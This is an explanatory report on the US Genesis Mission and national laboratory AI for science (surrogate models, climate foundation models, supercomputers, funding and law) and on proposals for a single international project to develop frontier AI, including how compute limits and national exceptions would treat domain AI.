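# National laboratory AI for science and an international frontier AI project

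## National laboratories, scientific AI and the idea of a joint project

Several governments run programmes that build and use artificial intelligence for scientific research, mostly through laboratories they own or fund. The American programme is the Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as an effort led by the US Department of Energy (DOE) to double scientific productivity within a decade. China and several European countries have programmes of their own. Some researchers have proposed that governments allow only a single international project to develop the most capable general-purpose AI. This raises a difficulty, because a government could join such a project and still want to keep some AI work in its own laboratories.

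### The laboratories

A national laboratory is a research institution that a state owns or funds to carry out public missions. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 of them. The system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. DOE still pays for the design and upkeep of nuclear warheads, and it also pays for particle accelerators and research on renewable energy.

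At 16 of DOE's 17 national laboratories, a contractor employs the staff and manages the work on a site that the government owns. DOE operates the remaining one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, for example, and Honeywell runs Sandia. The contractor-run laboratories are known in American law as federally funded research and development centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) gives their purpose as meeting long-term research needs that existing resources cannot meet as well.

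Each laboratory answers to an office within the Department of Energy. The department's *Office of Science Laboratories* sorts the laboratories into the groups below. Each budget is the group's total for fiscal year 2023.

| Office in charge | Laboratories | Main work | Combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson Lab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC | Mostly open science: physics, chemistry, materials, biology, computing | about $9.0 billion |
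| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | Nuclear weapons and other security research | about $11.8 billion |
| Other offices | Idaho, National Energy Technology Laboratory, National Laboratory of the Rockies, Savannah River | Nuclear, fossil and renewable energy; environmental clean-up | about $4.1 billion |

So three weapons laboratories receive nearly half the money, though part of it pays for civilian research.

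The science laboratories are unusually open. They host what DOE calls user facilities, such as X-ray sources, neutron sources and supercomputers. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* notes that these are available to researchers funded by other agencies or private companies. Qualified groups apply, expert panels rank the applications, and the successful groups pay nothing. More than 30,000 people a year have used the facilities this way. The weapons laboratories also publish research, but much of their work is classified. In 2022, Livermore had a smaller supercomputer, Lassen, for unclassified work alongside its main one, Sierra.

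The Department of Energy says that many of its laboratories' instruments exist nowhere else in the world. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, for example, focuses 192 laser beams on a pellet-sized capsule of hydrogen to make the nuclei fuse. AI companies own very large computing centres, but none owns a laser like that or the records of decades of fusion and weapons experiments. Such instruments and records are the main thing governments bring to AI for science.

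Fusion research at the facility has both an energy goal and a weapons goal. Livermore applies the same modelling methods to both, as well as to drug design, so the purpose of a piece of work is a better guide to whether it is civilian or military than the building or computer program it uses.

### Three kinds of AI in the laboratories

The oldest kind in regular use is the surrogate model, a fast AI approximation of a slow physics simulation. Researchers run the simulation thousands of times with different settings, then train a neural network to predict the outputs from the inputs. *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (2025) describes surrogates as demanding to train but requiring little computation to query. They let scientists try out far more designs than they could simulate in full. *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations*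 (2020) used a data set of 92,630 simulations of one class of fusion targets, run with HYDRA, the code that Livermore uses for its laser experiments.

Livermore's best-known use of the method came in late 2022. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* describes how a team combined hundreds of thousands of simulations with data from past laser shots, so that the networks could correct the simulations where they disagreed with experiments. A few days before the December 5 shot, the team put the chance that fusion would release more energy than the laser delivered at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the previous record design. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion reactions released 3.15.

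When an event given about even odds happens, that is weak evidence on its own that the forecast was good, and Kelli Humbird, one of the modellers, made much the same point afterwards. The forecast of the yield's size is more impressive, because the team had expected two to three times the 2021 record of 1.35 megajoules and got about 2.3 times. Still, surrogate models tend to do well on cases that fall between those they were trained on, and nobody should expect the same accuracy far outside that range.

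Surrogates can also be very small. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), the surrogate for another laser-fusion code has four layers of 256 units each and an average error of 1.4%. A more complex architecture did no better (1.43%).

A scientific foundation model is trained on a broad body of data from one or more scientific fields, and researchers can then apply it to many tasks there. ORBIT-2, from Oak Ridge, is a foundation model for climate. Global climate models produce maps too coarse to show what happens in one valley or city, and ORBIT-2 fills in the fine detail, which is called downscaling. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORBIT-2*, explain that most earlier AI systems for downscaling needed retraining for each new variable, resolution or region. A foundation model is meant to cover them together.

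The obstacle was the amount of computation required. ORBIT-2 belongs to a family of networks that cut an image into patches and compare every patch with every other, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the work. The Oak Ridge team split the map into overlapping tiles and gave each tile to a separate processor, reasoning that rainfall at one point depends mainly on conditions nearby. The work then grows only in proportion to the size of the map. This let them scale the model to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on 32,768 graphics processors, though even at that size it cannot write a program or summarise a paper. At a resolution of 7 kilometres over the continental United States, it scored 0.98 for precipitation and 0.99 for temperature on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

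General-purpose models can handle many unrelated tasks, including programming and AI research. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Private companies build the models that the American laboratories use most visibly. FedScoop reported that up to ten thousand laboratory employees would get access to generative AI under a programme that brought Anthropic's model Claude to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Some will use it as an assistant that answers questions, and others will use such models as agents. In an account of a student training event, Livermore explains that a chatbot mainly converses, while a coding agent can inspect files, edit code and run programs.

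Surrogates and scientific foundation models are both domain AI, meaning AI built for one field or a few, unlike general-purpose models. Laboratories increasingly combine the two kinds. Brian Spears, a Livermore physicist who worked on the 2022 fusion forecast, now describes the Genesis Mission's platform as "agent-first" and says it connects frontier models to scientific data, supercomputers and laboratory facilities. On such a platform, a general-purpose agent could set up a simulation, train a surrogate on the output and use it to pick the next experiment. The surrogate would still be domain AI, but it is much less clear what to call the whole system.

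Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Policy proposals use it as a rough measure of capability because large training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas.

### A single project for the most capable models

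A joint project here means a proposed international body that alone could develop frontier models, or AI above an agreed limit. No such project exists. The literature on how to design one is small, and much of it is openly provisional. The best-known early design is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which does not address whether states would agree to it. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from the research organisation Forethought, describes most of its contents as closer to work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but Forethought's notes use it to mean AI that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can, and more cheaply.

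The usual argument for a monopoly starts with competition. Safer ways of building AI may take longer or reduce performance, a drawback that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". A company that accepts this drawback risks losing ground to one that does not. Allowing only one developer and banning all others would remove that pressure, at least in theory. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, relies on the same mechanism, with a worldwide cap on compute that would let the consortium do its research without getting caught in a race.

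A related argument concerns time. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* assumes that progress could become extremely fast once AI systems do AI research, leaving governments very little time to respond. A developer without rivals could slow down during that period, and the note places a high value on pauses of even a few months. It also expects that a monopoly would find it easier to prevent theft of its model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

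Under the 2023 consortium, all member states would share the benefits. Forethought's design would also give countries that stay out part of the profits and access to some models, provided they respect the limits. This is partly for fairness and partly because a country that profits from the project has less reason to race against it or steal from it. Forethought also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), although its design gives the United States 52% of the votes.

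Some of the better objections come from the same authors. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed institution. Forethought's note raises concerns about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one place. Its author has also grown more doubtful since the first draft, because the acceleration may be milder than first assumed and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. If so, most of the case for a monopoly disappears. The racing argument also works only if the ban holds. One serious secret programme would bring back the competition, and the project's members would have only limited knowledge of their rival's progress.

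None of this requires stopping a fusion surrogate or a climate model, and the proposals usually exclude domain AI from their restrictions. Hausenloy and colleagues want such models to "flourish". They fear general systems whose abilities nobody can predict in advance, and a network that maps laser settings to neutron counts does not naturally fit that description. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* singles out the ability to do AI research as the most worrying, because it would set off the acceleration. A monopoly on everything above a compute limit would block useful AI, including AI that might help governments cope, along with the dangerous kind. The note therefore prefers a monopoly that covers only training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technology.

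Companies would also object less to the project if they could still do profitable work outside it, and countries that already had good scientific AI would feel less need to build a rival.

Whether domain AI stays safely outside the limits depends on the test, though. A limit based only on the number of operations applies regardless of a model's purpose. The small fusion surrogate would fall below any such limit, since training it on even a million examples would take roughly 10^14 operations. A large climate model such as ORBIT-2 could exceed one proposed limit but stay far below another. Its software reached 1.8 exaflops, or 1.8 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a training run would pass 10^24 operations, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023, in less than a week. It would take more than 17 years to reach the limit of 10^27 in Forethought's draft treaty.

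Purpose is a better guide but harder to police. The narrower monopoly that Forethought prefers would cover AI for engineering pathogens, and a model that designs proteins or viruses for medicine is domain AI by any ordinary definition. Forethought also admits that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things.

A joint project might also do science itself. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first results to be scientific breakthroughs like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, partly because sharing such results with one more country costs almost nothing. DOE's laboratories already exist to do similar work. They have the instruments and the data, and three of them have a weapons mission that no American government is likely to put under international management. A state in that position could ask for a national exception, a clause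 that lets members keep certain AI programmes outside the joint project. Would governments keep their scientific AI national in this way, and how would that affect the project?

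## From FASST to the Genesis Mission: mandate, money and law

A government is more likely to defend a programme that its own laws and budgets protect. The Genesis Mission has little such protection, because it rests on an executive order, Congress has passed no law establishing it, and most of the money DOE has awarded in its name comes from existing budgets. The national laboratories, however, were promoting the ideas behind it before any president took them up.

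### The laboratories' report and FASST

*Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of workshops that DOE ran in summer 2022. The programme committee had one member each from Argonne, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the three weapons laboratories, so AI for science and AI for weapons were part of the same plan from the start.

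The report covers six uses of AI: surrogate models, foundation models, inverse design (working back from a desired property to a material that has it), control of complex engineered systems, robotic laboratories, and programming. Most of these also appear in the 2025 executive order's list of what the mission's shared platform should offer. The report's chapter on the weapons agency, NNSA, has about eight pages on obstacles, while the chapters on open science and energy have about one each. Classified data and the need to certify warheads presumably make AI harder to adopt at NNSA.

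DOE turned this agenda into a proposal in May 2024, when it announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology, or FASST. A roadmap followed in July, with four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. According to the department's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024), the laboratories would convert data from their user facilities into a form AI can learn from, build more energy-efficient AI supercomputers, and develop trustworthy foundation models for problems such as new battery materials, power grids and fusion. Together these would make up "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems".

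Part of the case for FASST was that the government had fallen behind industry and needed its own AI capabilities. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that companies have put more than $100 billion into new AI data centres. DOE's Office of Science has about $8 billion a year for all its work. But a gap that wide is also a reason to doubt that a public programme could ever catch up, and IFP suggests that DOE may do better coordinating and taking on early risks than competing with the companies.

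FASST needed money that DOE did not have. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, which would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. Even if the bill had passed, it would not have provided any money, because an authorisation gives a programme a legal basis and usually a spending limit, and Congress then has to fund it through a separate appropriation. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. According to IFP, FASST never got beyond planning.

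Much of FASST's content survived the change of government. The Genesis Mission has the same lead department, the same 17 laboratories and much the same combination of data, supercomputers and scientific models. Some of the aims changed. FASST was meant to study how large AI systems behave and to make them safer, while the executive order that created the Genesis Mission has a good deal on cybersecurity but nothing on the safety of AI itself. The energy aim also changed, from clean energy to "energy dominance".

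### What the executive order does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. A president can use an executive order to direct how government departments use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but not to give them new powers or money. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, makes its instructions depend on available appropriations in seven places. The order puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of the work within DOE and gives the president's science adviser general leadership across the other agencies.

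The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project but sets no numerical target. The goal of doubling scientific productivity comes from a DOE press release, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead gives the aim as doubling the country's research and development output. These are quite different goals, since a country can double its output by doubling its spending, without raising productivity.

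It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the target had been reached. In December 2025 Darío Gil, the former head of IBM's research division who now directs the mission as DOE's Under Secretary for Science, gave Congress several measures of success: computing capacity, the size and readiness of the data sets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. All of these could improve a great deal without a matching rise in discoveries. Measuring a doubling also requires a starting figure, which none of them provides for American science as a whole.

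The vocabulary has become grander since then. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term "Super Intelligence" to projects that include a computer replica of an experimental fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and a system for managing geothermal reservoirs. Most of these projects are domain AI. Forethought's notes on an international project use the same word for AI far beyond human ability, so a treaty that restricted "superintelligence" without defining it could also cover projects like the geothermal one in California.

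The order did set firm dates for the early work.

| Deadline | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | Send the White House at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on February 12 |
| 90 days (February 22) | Identify the computing resources available | The order does not require publication |
| 120 days (March 24) | Identify initial data and models; plan how to add more data securely | The order does not require publication |
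| 240 days (July 22) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | The order does not require publication |
| 270 days (August 21) | Seek to demonstrate a first working platform on at least one challenge | On July 22 DOE promised its award winners access to the platform |
| 1 year (November 24) | Report to the president on progress | The order does not require publication |

DOE's list of challenges appears to have been about three weeks late, but this is uncertain because *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) gives the date DOE published the list, while the order only required DOE to send it to the White House. The science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies. The White House announced cross-agency challenges on July 22, about five months after that period would have ended.

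The platform probably arrived roughly on time. In February Gil said that his teams were on track for the coming deadlines, and Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, counts the unveiling of the platform among the first year's achievements. The order required little, because DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if it had the money. For the tasks in between, outsiders have little evidence apart from Gil's assurance. The annual report goes to the president through his science adviser and budget director, although Congress decides whether to fund another year.

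The cross-agency challenges mix civilian and military work. They include childhood cancer, water forecasting and the analysis of NASA's space data. They also include faster design and certification of nuclear weapon components, new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and methods for tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. If the American government wanted to exempt only its weapons work from a joint project, it would have to separate that work from a programme that deliberately combines it with civilian research.

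### How much money, and whose

The whole programme has no official price. Gil declined to give one in a February interview for FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Gil acknowledged that Congress ultimately controls the funding. The sums officials have announced are of very different kinds.

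| Date | Amount | What it is | Kind of money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $265 million | $150 million for DOE's civilian AI work and $115 million for NNSA | New appropriation, made before the order | Zhang |
| December 2025 | $320 million | Awards, largely to national laboratories | Mostly DOE's existing budgets, partly the July 2025 law | IFP |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Call for research proposals | Mostly DOE's existing budgets, partly the July 2025 law | Liu; IFP |
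| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | Pledges by many agencies | White House |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Twelve large research awards | DOE awards through the Office of Science | Department of Energy |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models and other help | Pledges by companies | Wilkinson |
| Fiscal year 2027 | $1.2 billion | Budget for a new Office of AI and Quantum | Request, which both chambers of Congress rejected | Wilkinson |
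| Fiscal year 2027 | About $468 million | Limit for Genesis work in a Senate draft | Not yet law | Wilkinson |

Adding up the rows would count some of the money twice. For example, the July 2025 law paid for part of the later awards.

That law, a large tax and spending package, is the clearest case of new money. Its $265 million for AI is about a ninth of what the FASST bill would have authorised for a single year. The $150 million for civilian work was for steps towards "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. Zhang reports that this money mainly pays for cleaning and preparing scientific data, although the description sounds close to the automated AI research that Forethought considers most worrying.

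The $320 million in awards from December 2025 partly funded older plans under a new name. DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The awards included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers, and $30 million for an Argonne-led consortium that builds scientific models.

The March 2026 call for proposals was more clearly a product of the mission. It offered $500,000 to $750,000 for Phase I projects and $6 million to $15 million over three years for Phase II projects. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as for its next largest call. DOE chose 278 in July, or fewer than 6%. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First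 Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Selection only began negotiations, and DOE could still withdraw before paying anything.

The largest project is to receive $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum, to speed up nuclear plant construction and make the plants cheaper to run. *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that this is about a fifth of the funding for all 278 projects. The total would then be around $300 million, roughly the amount of the original call, so October's $159 million was probably in addition to that.

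In October, DOE added twelve Phase II projects and six Phase I projects, which brought the number of projects from 278 to 296. DOE's own total for the first year is 297. The extra project may be a late addition or a counting error.

The figure of more than $5 billion covers several agencies, so it doesn't measure DOE's own spending on AI. Most of the money that officials have specified belongs to other departments. At the July summit the Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from 2027. NASA's administrator estimated his agency's share at over $100 million across several years, and DOE put in over $250 million for research awards. These come to about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion for everything else. The largest amount, the Defense Department's $1.3 billion, was for a year whose budget Congress had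 not yet passed. The White House also did not separate new spending from projects that agencies would have run anyway. The total is therefore close to useless as a budget, though it does indicate how many agencies want to take part.

### The new office and the fight over research funds

In November 2025, a few days before the order, DOE announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The journalist Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared DOE would carve the new office out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The 2027 budget request proposed $1.2 billion for the new office, mainly for three AI supercomputers, and a cut to the Office of Science from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion.

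Accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says it would be moved from the Office of Science. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) says it would come from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects in the 2021 infrastructure law. Zhang's account is more specific and explains why DOE left the sum out of its headline total. It also fits the wider plan, described in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*, to transfer $4.7 billion from that law to new programmes. The difference may matter little to scientists who depend on the Office of Science, which would lose about $1.1 billion in the same budget that gives $1.2 billion to a new part of DOE.

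The request would cut biological and environmental research by 54% and basic energy sciences by 20%, but advanced computing by only 1%. It would also cut the American contribution to ITER, the international fusion project in France, by 55% and put the savings into domestic fusion technology. Outside DOE, the administration asked for a 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which has paid for much of the basic research behind modern AI. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis awards were a good idea but no substitute for the foundation's work. In July the president's science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

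Congress has so far disagreed with most of this. The House spending bill gives the new office no money and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the administration wanted. The House committee still supports the mission but wants more detail on its costs and the infrastructure it needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Neither version had become law by late November. DOE was then running on a stopgap that kept spending at 2026 levels and was due to expire on December 11.

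Critics also accuse DOE of shifting already appropriated money from ordinary research grants to Genesis awards in 2026. The published figures are shaky. Granted AI's *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* puts the fall in nuclear physics grants at 18%, to $196 million. Another Granted AI article puts the fall in grant budgets for nuclear and particle physics at about a third. The company sells software for writing grant applications, so it stands to gain if applicants worry about funding. Gil rejected the accusation when Zhang interviewed him in November 2026.

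The budget records give the critics some support. Congress raised the nuclear physics budget from $826 million to $866 million in 2026, so if grants fell by anything like 18%, DOE made that choice itself. The Office of Science as a whole received only $10 million more than the year before. Yet the December awards and the March call together came to $613 million, and the law of July 2025 can account for at most $265 million of that. IFP, which supports the mission, names DOE's regular appropriations and the laboratories' discretionary research funds as the sources of the remaining $350 million or so.

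Some money has very likely moved from other research to AI, but probably less than the $350 million that the headline totals suggest. Some of the awards continued AI work that the Office of Science was already funding, and others spread their cost over several years. Running and building accelerators could also have absorbed money that once went to nuclear physics grants. Many of the new awards go to universities, too. A physicist who loses a grant for an experiment and wins a smaller one for applying AI to old data would appear in the figures for both lost grants and new AI awards.

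### How long the programme could last

Any president can cancel an executive order, and Trump canceled Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Gil told Axios that for the work to last, Congress must appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission. Neither had happened by late November, when Gil called Congress an "indispensable partner" in an effort that would take a decade.

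The mission's breadth may help him, because a long list of goals gives more people a reason to protect the money, although it is also harder to explain and manage. IFP criticises DOE for pursuing 26 challenges when the Manhattan Project had one goal, and adds that the March call used a list of 21 priority areas that only partly matched them. It advises DOE to choose a handful with measurable results, or else to concentrate on the platform. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but IFP also acknowledges that members of Congress may turn against a mission that no longer benefits the laboratory in their own state.

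FASST's history suggests that a future president might well drop the Genesis Mission but keep the supercomputers, the data and many of the projects. FASST had a roadmap, a bill with sponsors from both parties and the support of the laboratories, but it disappeared within a year of its announcement. Most of what it proposed then came back under a president who had little interest in continuing his predecessor's programmes. The laboratories wanted this work before either initiative existed, and both parties have generally supported it.

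Because the mission rests only on an executive order, a president who wanted to put part of its AI work under international control could rewrite the order without asking Congress to repeal anything, although a treaty would need the Senate's consent and new spending would need an appropriation. If Congress passed the law Gil wants, giving DOE a statutory duty to run a national platform for scientific AI, a later government could not simply trade it away in negotiations, and American diplomats would have a much stronger reason to insist on a national exception.

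## How the American platform works and whose models it runs

Such a law would protect the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computers, data, AI models and laboratory instruments. Section 3 of the executive order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary of Energy to establish and operate the platform. The national laboratories provide the instruments and most of the data. Private companies provide the most capable models and pay for some of the hardware, so a government that wanted to keep the platform national would own only part of it.

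### The computers

Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is the Genesis Mission's first new supercomputer. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on November 20 that it was live. StorageReview, in *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*, had said that funded projects should start using it in October, so any delay was short.

Argonne, in Illinois, is getting Equinox, a machine of about the same size. According to Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, which summarises an interview with Gil, Equinox will have roughly 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. It was also due in 2026, but if Lux was the first to go live, Equinox was presumably not running by November 20.

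Larger machines are due later. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gives 2028 as the due date for one called Discovery, and NNSA (2026) has announced two for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

| Machine | Laboratory | Companies | Size or type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | About 10,000 GPUs | Live by November 2026 |
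| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | About 10,000 GPUs | Due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 GPUs | Planned for 2027 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | Successor to Frontier, for simulation and AI | Planned for 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors | Plans announced July 2026 |

The Department of Energy (DOE) announced Lux and Discovery on the same day in October 2025, and Lux was running within 13 months. DOE credits the speed to a new kind of partnership. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, AMD is investing its own money in Lux alongside DOE's. Lux also uses processors AMD was already selling, which probably helped at least as much. In return, AMD gets closer to the research. It invites scientists with funded projects to bring it their models and data problems, and offers to help find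 work that suits the machine.

The new machines have to run both physics simulations and neural networks. Simulations usually need numbers with about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, and a chip can process many more of those each second. According to slides from Idaho National Laboratory, DOE's supercomputers total more than 4 zettaflops, or 4 × 10^21 operations a second, at low precision. One of today's best AI chips performs roughly 10^16 such operations a second, so Lux and Equinox together would supply only about a twentieth of that total. Most of it very likely comes from machines that DOE has not yet switched on, above all Solstice.

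Gil expects Solstice to be the largest cluster for science in the world, though it would still be small by industry standards. The Idaho slides put the combined power demand of all DOE's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts, while Gil mentions private AI data centres planned at up to 10 gigawatts, more than forty times as much.

### Data and the American Science Cloud

Data is the laboratories' oldest advantage over the companies. Slides the Department of Energy presented in March 2026 list measurements from X-ray and neutron sources, particle collisions, operating records from reactors and the power grid, and eight decades of notes, reports and images from experiments and nuclear tests. Some of these records are still on paper and some are classified, so much of the early work is finding them and putting them into a common format. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, the Argonne-led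 group that builds scientific models, has people it calls "data detectives" who work out what data exists and where it is.

The consortium's other teams build software that many projects can reuse. They work on testing models, combining text with images and measurements, coordinating agents, and safety and security. One team is called "AI Self Improvement". The slides give only its name, which could cover anything from automated AI research to software that tunes a small surrogate model.

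The American Science Cloud connects all this to its users. It is designed to let a university group that wants to predict how an alloy behaves under radiation, for example, log in once, search separate catalogues of data and models, adapt a model to its own measurements, and run the training at a DOE computing centre or on a commercial cloud. The design centres on a set of agents, powered by reasoning models, that can carry out a chain of such steps and monitor the result. A sensitive project would run in a closed-off part of the system.

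In March the cloud had 17 infrastructure partners, including the big computing centres at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, the fast network that links the laboratories, and General Atomics, which runs the DIII-D fusion device in San Diego. An expert group was still working out how to vet users and protect the system from attack. This is hard because the platform serves both weapons scientists and university students. IFP recommends software that limits each user to part of a data set or model.

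The cloud opened in July. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first funding round gave access to 342 organisations, which are taking part in the mission's first 278 projects. The Department of Energy (DOE) counts 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofit organisations and 14 others. Access therefore comes with an award, at least for now. IFP asks whether DOE wants a ready-made tool for any scientist or something closer to its existing user facilities, where groups compete for time. So far the cloud looks more like a user facility.

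### Instruments and autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. For example, a model proposes a recipe for a new material, a robot makes a sample, an instrument measures it, and the model uses the result to choose the next recipe. Brian Spears, now the mission's technical director, wants the whole platform to run such loops, so that each experiment improves the model that plans the next one.

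According to IFP, Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge pioneered autonomous laboratories for materials, but start-ups such as Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI have since raised large sums to do the same. IFP therefore wants DOE to automate areas that companies neglect. One candidate is research on microbes that live without oxygen, for which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is already working with Ginkgo Bioworks on a robotic laboratory.

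Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* lists connected autonomous laboratories among the mission's core systems. More computing helps this part of the platform least. A model can propose a thousand alloys in a second, but a furnace still takes hours to cool, and time at an X-ray source is scarce.

### A fusion project, from data to experiment

In October the Department of Energy chose Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, to lead a project on a digital twin of SPARC, the company's demonstration fusion device. A digital twin is a computer replica that users update to match a real machine. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold very hot hydrogen gas, or plasma, in place. If the plasma becomes unstable, it can collapse within milliseconds and damage the chamber wall, so operators want to test their settings on a replica first.

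Gil's account of AI in fusion shows how such a project would proceed. Fusion researchers have decades of measurements from earlier devices, which they use to check their physics simulations. The most detailed simulations take weeks or months to run. Researchers train a surrogate model on the simulation output, and Gil says surrogates make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster. At 10,000 times the speed, a week-long simulation would take about a minute, so engineers could compare many designs and operating plans in a day.

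The next step is to use the models to control the plasma. Gil cites joint work by Google DeepMind, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and others on AI that adjusts the plasma's operating parameters to make it more stable and productive. Measurements from each run of the real machine would then go back into the twin, much as Livermore used past laser shots to correct its simulations before the 2022 ignition experiment.

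The twin will probably perform worst in SPARC's first months of operation, when operators would need it most. SPARC has much stronger magnets than the tokamaks that produced most of the existing data, so its surrogates would be working beyond the range of their training. The award is only two months old, so there are no results yet.

### Targets and results

Most of the impressive numbers in the Genesis Mission are targets. The best explained target is for a study of the Texas power grid that Brookhaven National Laboratory wants to run with Grid FM, an AI model that imitates the usual calculations of how power flows. Planners want to test more than 1,000 places where a new plant or customer could connect, against 4,000 possible failures and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. This requires more than 10 billion calculations. Gil says they would take 20 years with conventional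 methods, and the team expects Grid FM to finish in two months.

The two-month figure comes from dividing 20 years by Grid FM's speedup, which Gil puts at about 100 times. The calculation leaves out how often the model is wrong. Planners run such studies to find the rare combinations of failures that cause blackouts, and a model with a very small average error can still miss them. A useful test would compare Grid FM with the conventional method on a sample of the worst cases.

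| Figure | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas grid study in two months | 20 years by conventional methods | Expected |
| Grid connection studies start up to a year earlier | Current process, in which 80% to 90% of applications have faults | Expected |
| Grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster | Current planning | Target |
| Nuclear plants delivered at least twice as fast, with operating costs down by more than 50% | Current plants | Target |
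| Planning and paperwork at hazardous nuclear sites down by 50% | Current practice | Target |
| Response to a nuclear threat within hours | Days | Target |

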